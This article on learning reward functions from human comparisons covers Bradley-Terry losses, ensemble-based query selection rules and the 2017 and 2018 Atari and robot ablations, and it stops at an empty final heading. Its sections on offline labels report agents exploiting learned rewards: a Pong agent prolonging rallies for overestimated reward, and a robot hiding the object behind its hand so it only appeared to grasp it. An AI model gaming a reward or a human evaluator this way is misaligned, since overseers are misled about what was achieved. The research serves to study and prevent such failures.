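# Reward model ensembles and query selection in learning from human preferences

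## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an agent, or a language model, on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, and a rule that looks right may have loopholes. RLHF instead learns the rule from comparisons. People look at two pieces of behaviour, such as two short videos of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot, and say which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred behaviour the higher score, and the agent trains on those scores.

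Each judgement takes human time, so much research concerns which pairs to show people. A common approach is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same task, using different data samples or random starts, and show people the pairs on which the models disagree. It is not settled whether this beats picking pairs at random. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) tabulate about twenty studies of query selection and say it is still an open question which selection rule suits which situation.

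### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop the form that most later work on games and simulated robots starts from. It consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy, the network that chooses actions, interacts with its environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
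2. A selection step cuts short segments out of those trajectories, pairs them and sends the pairs to a person.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the new reward model goes back to the first process.

The scheme is affordable because the processes run without waiting for each other. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data.

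One difficulty with this loop is that the reward function changes while the policy is training on it, and the clips available for comparison change with the policy. Some systems avoid this by using behaviour recorded in advance. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) takes all its candidate pairs from an existing dataset and trains the policy only after the reward model is finished.

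### From judgements to scores

A comparison says which clip is better, and the reward model has to produce a number for every moment. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward of taking action $a_t$ on observation $o_t$, and $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the total over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

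$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\hat R(\sigma^2) - \hat R(\sigma^1))}.$$

Only the difference in totals matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a game. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[\, \mu \ln p + (1-\mu) \ln (1-p) \,\big].$$

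Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment, and $\mu$ records the answer: 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 2 and another a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. The comparison adds 0.313 to the loss if the person prefers the first clip and 1.313 if they prefer the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals is the predicted probability minus the label, so gradient descent widens the gap after the expected answer, where the slope is −0.269, and narrows it after the unexpected one, where the slope is 0.731. The loss doesn't indicate which moment of a clip earned the preference, so the network has to learn that from many clips that overlap in some respects and differ in others.

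The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap in reward is large. Real labellers make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a uniformly random response, which lowers the 0.731 probability above to 0.708.

Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change. The constant can still affect the policy if the agent can end an episode early. Adding 1 to the reward of every step can make it worthwhile to continue, while subtracting 1 can make it worthwhile to stop, even though both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well.

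Comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward either. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) use a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves every true preference unchanged, so they cap the length of the weight vector. In the Bradley-Terry formula, larger gaps mean fewer errors, but this fixes the scale only for an assumed level of noise. A more general version multiplies the gap by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which is higher for a more reliable labeller. Doubling all rewards while halving $\beta$ changes no prediction, so the data can determine only the product of the two. When $\beta$ is set to 1 by convention, a large learned gap may mean that one clip is much better or just that the labellers were consistent. Christiano and colleagues fixed both the offset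 and the scale by normalising the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation before the policy trained on them.

### Regularising the reward model and regularising the policy

If the labels are consistent and the network can fit them all, the loss keeps falling as the scale of the rewards grows, so training pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1 even with only a few hundred labels. Regularisation counteracts this. Christiano and colleagues penalised the squared size of the network's weights (L2 regularisation) and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some domains they also used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

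Work on language models uses the same word for a constraint on the policy. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of behaviour that people have compared. A policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find outputs that score well for bad reasons, and the learned reward then rises while true quality falls (over-optimisation). The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. For prompts $x$ and responses $y$, training maximises

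$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the log ratio under the policy is the KL divergence, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A response that training has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a penalty of $\lambda \ln 10$, about $2.3\lambda$, and needs that much extra reward to offset it. Because the scale of the reward is open, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\lambda$, a given $\lambda$ means little apart from the reward model it is used with.

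L2 regularization and dropout make the reward model's scores less brittle, while the KL penalty doesn't change the scores but limits how far training can move the policy to increase them.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A single reward model predicts a probability for each pair but does not indicate how much evidence supports it. An ensemble gives a rough indication. Bootstrap sampling trains each member on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the database until it is as large as the database itself. Each sample repeats some comparisons and omits about 37% of them (a fraction $1/e$). Christiano and colleagues trained their members this way and held out the same fraction as each member's validation set. They normalised each member's outputs separately, so that the member with the largest scale would not dominate, then averaged them to get the policy's reward. Shin and colleagues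 found that different random starting weights alone produced a diverse enough set.

The spread among members' predictions is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the judgements and remains however much data one collects. For example, labellers will keep disagreeing about which of two clips is better if the robot walks equally well in both, so asking them again adds no information. The ensemble may also disagree about two clips of a movement that nobody has judged yet, but a few answers would resolve that disagreement.

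Disagreement among ensemble members is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because members that share an architecture and most of their data can make the same errors. Untrained networks whose scores are all near zero will also show little disagreement, since each predicts a roughly 50% chance of either option being preferred in almost any pair, even though they have not yet learned from any comparisons.

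### Three rules for choosing pairs

An acquisition rule scores candidate pairs so that the system can send the highest-scoring ones to people to compare. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, and member $i$ predicts probability $p_i$ that a person will prefer the first item in a pair. Let $\bar p$ be the mean of these predictions, and let $H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ be the entropy, in nats, of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability $p$. The entropy peaks at 0.693 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain.

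- Entropy of the mean prediction: $H(\bar p)$
- Disagreement: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$
- Expected information gain: $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)$

Take three members and two candidate pairs. For pair A they predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5; for pair B, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average of the members' entropies | 0.693 | 0.448 |
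| Disagreement (variance) | 0 | 0.107 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.245 |

The entropy of the mean is the same for both pairs because it measures total uncertainty, regardless of the source. The other two rules select pair B, where one ensemble member is fairly confident that the first item is better and another is fairly confident that the second is, so any answer will be evidence against one of them.

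The 0.245 is how much the answer to pair B reduces uncertainty about which member is right. If the three members start with equal weights and the person answers "the first", Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability it gave to that answer. After normalization, the weights become 0.067, 0.333 and 0.6, and their entropy falls by 0.245 nats, from 1.0986 to 0.8532. The opposite answer reverses the order of the weights and reduces entropy by the same amount. With pair A, all three weights stay at one third whichever answer the person gives. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) expressed the rule in this form, as the mutual information between the unknown answer and the model's parameters, and gave it the name still used, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that a high score requires a high first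 term and a low second term, which means that the models' combined prediction is uncertain while each model's own prediction is confident.

The second term alone is a poor rule for choosing pairs. Some studies have ranked pairs by the average of the members' entropies, but Kaufmann and colleagues object that this measures aleatoric uncertainty and so favors the pairs whose answers the response model predicts to be most random, which are also the hardest for a person to judge. In the table, this rule would pick A.

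Disagreement and information gain agree here, but they don't always. Suppose the members predict 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59 for pair C, and 0.01, 0.10 and 0.19 for pair D. The variance is 0.0054 in both cases, but the information gain is 0.011 for C and 0.036 for D, because going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by much more than going from 41% to 50%. The literature also uses "disagreement" in more than one sense. Shin and colleagues count votes, giving a pair a score of $q(1-q)$ if a fraction $q$ of the members favours the first item. Four members that predict 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 therefore produce the maximum score of 0.25, even though the variance of their probabilities is only 0.0001.

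All three rules score each pair in isolation, so a system that selects the top few hundred pairs at once may collect near-duplicates. Biyik and colleagues focus on this problem and build batches that are diverse as well as informative.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that information gain targets uncertainty about a model's parameters, which can differ from uncertainty about the predictions one will need. For an agent, a query is wasted if it reduces uncertainty about the reward in situations the agent's policy will never reach. Christiano and colleagues selected queries by ensemble variance but called this a crude approximation. Their ideal was to select by the expected value of information, which is how much the answer to a query would improve the outcome on average.

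### Where the ideas came from

Choosing queries by disagreement long predates deep reinforcement learning. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trained a committee of learners on the same data and then queried the example they disagreed on most. In its analysis of two toy problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of queries. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) applied the idea to behaviour. Its learner drew two policies from its current beliefs about the target policy and posed a query when they produced clearly different short trajectories from the same starting state. A second rule, about ten times slower to compute, picked the pair of trajectories whose comparison would change those beliefs most. On Mountain Car, a task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, random selection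 needed more than 500 queries to match 50 from the slower rule. On two of the other three tasks, a swinging robot and a bicycle, active selection did only slightly better than random, in the robot's case because 25 random queries were already enough. A program answered all the queries using the response model that the learner assumed, so the Mountain Car result probably overstates the benefit of active selection.

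Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, cared more about finding a competent policy than learning an accurate reward. Their expert ranked each new demonstration against the best so far. To choose the next demonstration, they approximated a criterion that takes the higher of the candidate's utility and the current best's under each utility function consistent with the rankings so far, then averages the results. A candidate scores well if it might be a real improvement, but uncertainty about it doesn't raise its score by itself. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment task, but the expert had to judge whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their use of short clips allowed about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

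Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, asked for numerical ratings, reasoning that a comparison yields only one bit. They trained a probabilistic reward model while a robot learned to grasp, and queried the expert only when the ratio of the model's uncertainty about an outcome (epistemic) to the noise in the ratings (aleatoric) exceeded a threshold. They also limited the KL divergence between successive policies, which caps the size of each update, whereas the KL penalty used with language models penalizes total distance from a fixed starting policy.

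By 2017, a designer could combine an ensemble, a selection rule, online collection, regularisation and short clips. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one of these components and measures the change in performance.

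## The 2017 experiments that removed one component at a time

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined all five components in one system and trained agents with six altered versions of it to measure each part's contribution. Performance clearly dropped in the version that gathered every label at the start of training and in the version that compared single moments instead of clips. Choosing queries by disagreement had mixed effects and lowered performance on some tasks.

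### The full system

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Behaviour became reward in five steps:

1. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it would show, taking them from the agent's latest behaviour.
2. Each network predicted the probability that the first clip in a pair would win, and the system kept the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance among the three predictions.
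3. A person, or a program standing in for one, compared the clips in each of those pairs, and the answers went into the database.
4. Each network trained on its own bootstrap sample of the database.
5. The system normalised each network's output separately and averaged the three to get the agent's reward.

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the robot) and 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 time steps). The reward networks for the robot tasks had two layers of 64 units. Those for Atari were convolutional and took four consecutive screen images as input.

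The team trained the policy with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, using advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that led to more reward. The team preferred these methods because earlier work had used them successfully with rewards that change during training. They kept the usual settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions that keeps the agent exploring while its reward function shifts.

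The coefficient of the L2 penalty was adjusted during training to keep each network's validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss. If the training loss is 0.30 and the validation loss is 0.60, the ratio of 2 suggests that the network is memorising its comparisons, so the coefficient should rise. If the training loss is 0.60 and the validation loss is 0.62, the penalty is probably too strong for the network to learn all it could from the data, so the coefficient should fall. The later software library imitation includes a similar rule, which scales the coefficient up by a constant factor when the ratio is above a chosen interval and scales it down when the ratio is below. A fixed coefficient would have had to suit a database that grew from 175 comparisons to 700 during a robot run. The Atari networks also used dropout and batch normalisation, which standardises the signals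 inside a network.

The assumed 10% chance of a random answer limits how much one surprising label can change the reward model. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, which never falls below 0.05. Suppose the current totals favour the second clip by 5 points and the label favours the first. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals is −0.993, close to its limit of −1. With the random-answer term, it is −0.107. Under this assumption, a label that contradicts a confident prediction is probably a mistake, so it has little effect on the network. This is a drawback when the label is right and the network is wrong.

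The labelling rate was highest at the beginning. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$ of its starting value, so it halved by 2 million frames and fell to a quarter by 6 million. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the reward model was trained on them for 200 epochs before the agent began to learn. Without this pretraining, an agent might settle irreversibly into a bad policy while its reward was still meaningless. The Atari rate then fell in proportion to $5\times10^6/(T+5\times10^6)$. The schedule balanced the need for a usable reward model early against the need to keep some labels for situations a better agent would reach later.

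The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would influence it enough when the agent's behaviour had changed. In a run with 5,500 labels, the first 500 comparisons were no longer used for training by the time the 3,500th label arrived.

Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the task from the environments. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which can teach an agent that falling matters even if it never sees a reward. The team replaced these endings with penalties in the true reward, and the agent had to learn about the penalties through comparisons. They hid the ends of lives and episodes from the Atari agents and blacked out the score on the screen. They also dropped the robots' penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque.

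### Results with every component in place

Contractors who were unfamiliar with the algorithm supplied most of the human labels on the standard tasks. Their instructions for Atari were to play the game for five minutes, then pick the clip "in which better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which adds up the reward inside the clip. A person who prefers a clip because it seems likely to lead to points later is instead judging value, the expected future reward. A conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people's preferences do reflect value, or something like it.

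The instructions for judging the robots were close to a written reward function. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the main criterion was movement to the right, and height was used only to break ties.

Most runs used synthetic labels. A program added up the true reward in each clip and chose the clip with the higher total, or declared a tie if they were equal. Ties were fairly common on Atari because many clips contained no points, though they never made up a large majority of the data.

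On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, but their progress was less stable. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, and at worst half as efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels significantly outperformed synthetic ones, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

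With 1,400 synthetic labels, robots trained on the learned reward performed slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the agent got useful feedback sooner. Another reviewer of the paper was not satisfied with this explanation and asked for a more rigorous analysis, since the synthetic labels came from the true reward and should have been strictly less useful than the reward itself. The conference version mentions two other possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the use of the entropy bonus. If either is right, the advantage came from a setting of the reinforcement learning algorithm and had little to do with comparisons.

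The results on the seven Atari games were more uneven. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually came close but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but didn't match it. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Q\*bert the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels outperformed one trained on the true score with A3C, a close relative of A2C. An agent that drives at random seldom passes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards passing. Each result with human labels comes from a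 single run.

The team also taught agents behaviours for which no reward function existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, using less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. A backflip has no true score, so the ablations used the standard tasks.

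### The six altered versions

| Version | Change to the full system | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Pairs drawn uniformly at random; three networks as before | Robots and Atari |
| No ensemble | One network; pairs drawn at random | Robots and Atari |
| No online queries | All labels gathered at the beginning of training | Robots and Atari |
| No regularisation | No L2 penalty; only dropout | Robots and Atari |
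| No segments | Clips one time step long | Robots |
| Target | Each clip's true total reward in place of comparisons, fitted by squared error | Robots and Atari |

Every robot run used 700 synthetic labels, and each published curve averages five runs. The Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and three runs per curve. The only exceptions were the version that the appendix calls "pretraining", presumably the one without online queries, which used 5,000 labels, and the target version on BeamRider, which had two runs. Christiano and colleagues published all the results as learning curves. They comment on the results for query selection, early labels, single frames and true totals, but not on those for the single network or the missing L2 penalty.

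Some of the labels in the table are imprecise. "No ensemble" removes both averaging and query selection, because a single network has no disagreement to select by. Comparing the full system with "random queries" isolates the effect of selection, and comparing "random queries" with "no ensemble" isolates the effect of averaging. "No regularisation" on Atari still leaves dropout in place. None of the six versions removes the 10% random-answer term, and synthetic labels would have been a poor test of it because the program that generates them never answers at random. Removing one part at a time also does not show how the parts depend on each other.

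### Selecting by disagreement, and averaging

Christiano and colleagues state that selecting queries by variance impaired performance in some tasks, but they don't say why. Gleave and Irving (2022) describe the same experiments more favourably in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They write that the method improved sample efficiency, or performance for a given number of labels, in around three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks, though the results varied greatly between environments. That fraction is their own summary of the results, and neither paper identifies what the tasks that benefited had in common. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), including Irving, chose clips uniformly because ensemble-based selection had brought no improvement and had slowed the reward model's updates.

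Tenfold oversampling may be part of the reason. Suppose the system selects 100 queries from 1,000 candidate pairs. Fifty of the candidates involve some strange movement, such as a robot thrashing on its back, and the three networks disagree about these most. Strange pairs are then 5% of the candidates but half of the queries. If the agent would have stopped thrashing anyway, those labels teach the reward model a distinction that the policy doesn't need and leave fewer labels for ordinary walking. But the extra queries can help if the reward model wrongly scores the strange movement highly and a few labels would correct it. The same rule could therefore help on one task and hurt on another. A variance computed from three predictions is also a noisy estimate, so some pairs will be chosen by luck.

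The low cost of labels also limited the benefit of better queries. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A selection rule that halved the number of labels would have saved $18 a run. The team concluded that reducing labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That holds for simple judgements by non-experts, but fewer labels would save more money if each one needed a specialist or several minutes of reading.

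An ensemble might be useful even if its disagreement is a poor guide to choosing queries, because averaging makes the reward steadier. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this separately from query selection by choosing all queries at random. They compared a single reward network with the average of five in a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that trained alongside the reward model did about equally well in both cases.

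The single network and the average of five networks gave different results when the reward model was frozen and a new policy was derived from it alone. With a single network, some of the new policies did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned almost no reward. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent.

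McKinney and colleagues trace this to the outer room. The original agent seldom went there, so the comparisons included few clips of it, and the networks' scores for it had little basis in data. A single network sometimes gave a spot in the outer room a higher reward than anything in the inner room, and a new policy would go straight there. Averaging lowers such peaks because different networks tend to err in different places. If the errors were fully independent, averaging three networks would reduce their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.7, and averaging five by about 2.2. The real gain is smaller because networks with the same design and overlapping data share some errors.

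The 2017 curves show only the policy that trained alongside the reward model, so they could not have revealed this kind of benefit. But a two-room grid is a very simple test, and McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

### Labels gathered only at the start

The version without online queries performed poorly and sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. The best-known case is from Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

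Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the occupancy distribution, which describes how often each situation comes up while the agent acts. This distribution changes as the policy improves. Write $d_\pi$ for the distribution of clips that a policy $\pi$ produces, $R$ for a clip's true total reward and $\hat R$ for the predicted total. The policy trains to raise the average predicted total, which splits into two parts:

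$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim d_\pi}[\hat R(\sigma)] = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim d_\pi}[R(\sigma)] + \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim d_\pi}[\hat R(\sigma) - R(\sigma)].$$

A policy's average predicted reward is its true performance plus the reward model's average error on the clips that the policy now produces. The policy can raise this sum by playing better or by moving into situations where the model overestimates the reward. Labels on clips from an untrained policy $\pi_0$ keep the error small on the clips that $\pi_0$ produces, but they do little to reduce it on clips that only a better player would produce, which become more common as the policy improves.

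In Pong, an untrained player misses the ball most of the time, so its clips show many points lost and very few won. If one clip in a thousand showed a point won, 5,000 comparisons, with two clips each, would contain about ten such clips. The reward model would learn from the rest that letting the ball past is bad, but it would learn little about winning points. A policy trained on this reward learns to return the ball and soon plays rallies unlike any in the labelled clips. A label comparing a rally with a winning shot would help correct the reward model, but no more labels are being collected.

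That account explains why the agent has no particular reason to score, but not fully why it would prefer a rally to a winning shot. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) says that when feedback ends early, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations it has received no feedback on, and its estimates can be too high. In the paper's example, the agent had found that hitting the ball back and forth brought more predicted reward than winning or losing a point. A rally earns nothing under the true reward, so any positive prediction for it is error, which is the second term of the equation. The agent can collect that predicted reward for as long as the rally lasts.

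The same pattern appears outside Pong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that relied on the wrong features of the behaviour. Optimising such a reward generally drove the policy away from the reward model's training data, and the predicted reward was high while the true reward was low.

With online collection, people compare clips from the current policy, so a loophole tends to appear in the queries soon after the agent begins to use it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives this as the main argument for online feedback. Users who notice an attempt to exploit the reward model can correct it, which is impossible if the model is frozen. This works only if people can see the problem. In a grasping task described by OpenAI, a robot learned to place its hand between the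 camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. People labeling more clips from the same camera would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Labels that follow the policy closely can also limit the reward model to too narrow a range of behaviour. McKinney and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the agent's total training, with settings including 1 million and 8 million steps. More training between rounds of labelling produced better agents, but when they froze the reward models and trained new agents from scratch, the reward models from the longer runs gave worse results.

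The comparisons from one of the longest runs consisted mostly of high-reward clips, while those from a short run covered the whole range of rewards. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained on the long run's comparisons overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a new policy that can barely move. They saw no significant effect like this in their grid environments. If they are right about HalfCheetah, a system needs labels on clumsy behaviour as well as on the current policy. The 2017 schedule supplied both on the robot tasks, where a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. On Atari, the 3,000-label buffer eventually discarded the early labels.

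### Clips, single frames and true totals

Cutting the clips to one time step made a large difference on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues write that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. They did not run this version on Atari because the reward model there takes several consecutive frames as input.

They also found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. For example, if comparing 30-frame clips teaches the reward model five times as much as comparing single frames, the longer clips are five times as helpful per answer but only a sixth as helpful per frame watched. They are less helpful per frame partly because one answer covers all 30 frames and doesn't indicate which of them mattered.

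The more relevant measure depends on how labellers spend their time. With short clips, they needed a while just to understand the situation, and cutting clips to below one or two seconds saved hardly any time in early experiments. With longer clips, labelling time rose roughly linearly with clip length. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips in that linear range.

A simple model shows why this is sensible. Let $I(L)$ be the information gained from comparing clips of length $L$, which rises with $L$ but by less and less, and let $t(L)$ be the time it takes to answer. The aim is to maximize $I(L)/t(L)$. While $t$ is flat, a longer clip adds information without taking more time. Once $t$ grows in proportion to $L$, each extra second of viewing adds less information than the one before, so the ratio falls. The best length is therefore where $t$ starts to rise. The model assumes that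 people compare long clips as reliably as short ones, but on Atari the team found that longer clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context. The ablation compared only single steps with 1.5-second clips, and its synthetic labels took no human time, so it doesn't test this choice of length.

In the target version, the program gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better, even though a number carries more information than a choice between two clips. They think this is because the scale of rewards varies so much. If a stumbling robot earns a total of 1 in a clip and a running robot earns 100, a 10% error adds 0.01 to the squared error on the first clip and 100 on the second. Training then goes almost entirely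 toward reducing errors on clips of good running, and the model learns little about the difference between bad and slightly less bad, which matters most for a robot early in training. With comparisons, a pair of stumbling clips counts as much as a pair of running clips.

On Atari the team clipped the rewards so that the reward model effectively had to predict only their sign, which removed the problem of scale. Training on true totals and training on comparisons then gave significantly different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons on Atari therefore rests on the reason Christiano and colleagues originally chose them, which was that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

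## The 2018 Atari study: uniform queries and frozen reward models

A year after the 2017 experiments, three of the same researchers and some new colleagues studied Atari again, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm and recordings of an expert playing each game. They dropped the ensemble and picked queries at random. They also trained new agents on frozen reward models, which received no further labels. In three of the nine games, the new agent's predicted reward rose while its actual score fell sharply.

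### Nine games, demonstrations and comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games from the 2017 study and left out Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent exploring at random rarely scores. A professional game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The quality varied, and in Pong the tester lost by eight points on average.

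The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. DQfD, the version that also learns from demonstrations, adds a training term that pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for the alternatives by a fixed margin. A DQN learns from batches drawn from a large store of past experience. In this study the store held no rewards, and the current reward model computed them for each batch when the agent drew it.

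A run went as follows:

1. The agent learned to imitate the demonstrations and then played the game to produce the first clips.
2. An annotator compared 500 pairs of clips, each 25 steps long as in 2017, and the reward model trained on the answers.
3. The agent trained on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
4. For 500 rounds, the agent played 100,000 steps, the annotator compared pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far.

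The team tested a full budget of 6,800 labels and smaller budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The labelling rate fell during training, from roughly 50 pairs a round to about five with the full budget. Most labels were synthetic, and the team ran each synthetic setting three times.

Demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. The change of algorithm also had a large effect. Without demonstrations, the DQN agent scored about 1,600 on Enduro with 6,800 labels, while the 2017 agent had scored 0 with 5,500. On BeamRider, the DQN agent scored 3,000 and the 2017 agent 10,000. Given these differences, a result about one component under one algorithm may not hold under the other.

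### Random queries

Ibarz and colleagues write that they would ideally have selected clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but they rejected the 2017 ensemble method because it was slower than random selection and no better.

The loss of speed is plausible. Each round trained one network on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs, and training three would take three times the computation. The agent also drew 32 stored steps for every four new ones it played, so the reward model had to score at least eight steps for each new step. Averaging three networks would triple that work too.

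Ibarz and colleagues reported in a single sentence that query selection brought no improvement. They published no scores for the comparison and did not say which games it covered, how many runs it included or whether the agents had demonstrations. An appendix describes seven other disappointing ideas and observations but omits this one. None of the paper's three conference reviewers asked about it.

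The sentence is still some evidence against query selection, because people who knew the 2017 method well tried it again and saw no gain large enough to be worthwhile. But they could easily have missed a modest gain, since scores in a game like Breakout varied widely between runs, and in that sentence they don't report that selection did any harm. Some of the same researchers still considered the idea promising. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, from the same year, lists better uncertainty estimates as a way to find the most informative queries.

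Later results on query selection are mixed. Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from ensemble-based selection with language models. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from entropy-based queries, though random queries recovered most of the achievable return. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) selects queries by disagreement because that method had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison.

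A more recent Atari experiment, in *OPRIDE* (2026), used selected queries and real people. Fifteen evaluators with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, and the method achieved the best results in the paper on all five games. The method learns from stored behaviour and also changes how the policy discounts future reward. *OPRIDE* attributes part of the success to the discounting change, so the Atari scores don't isolate the effect of choosing queries.

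### Regularising a single network

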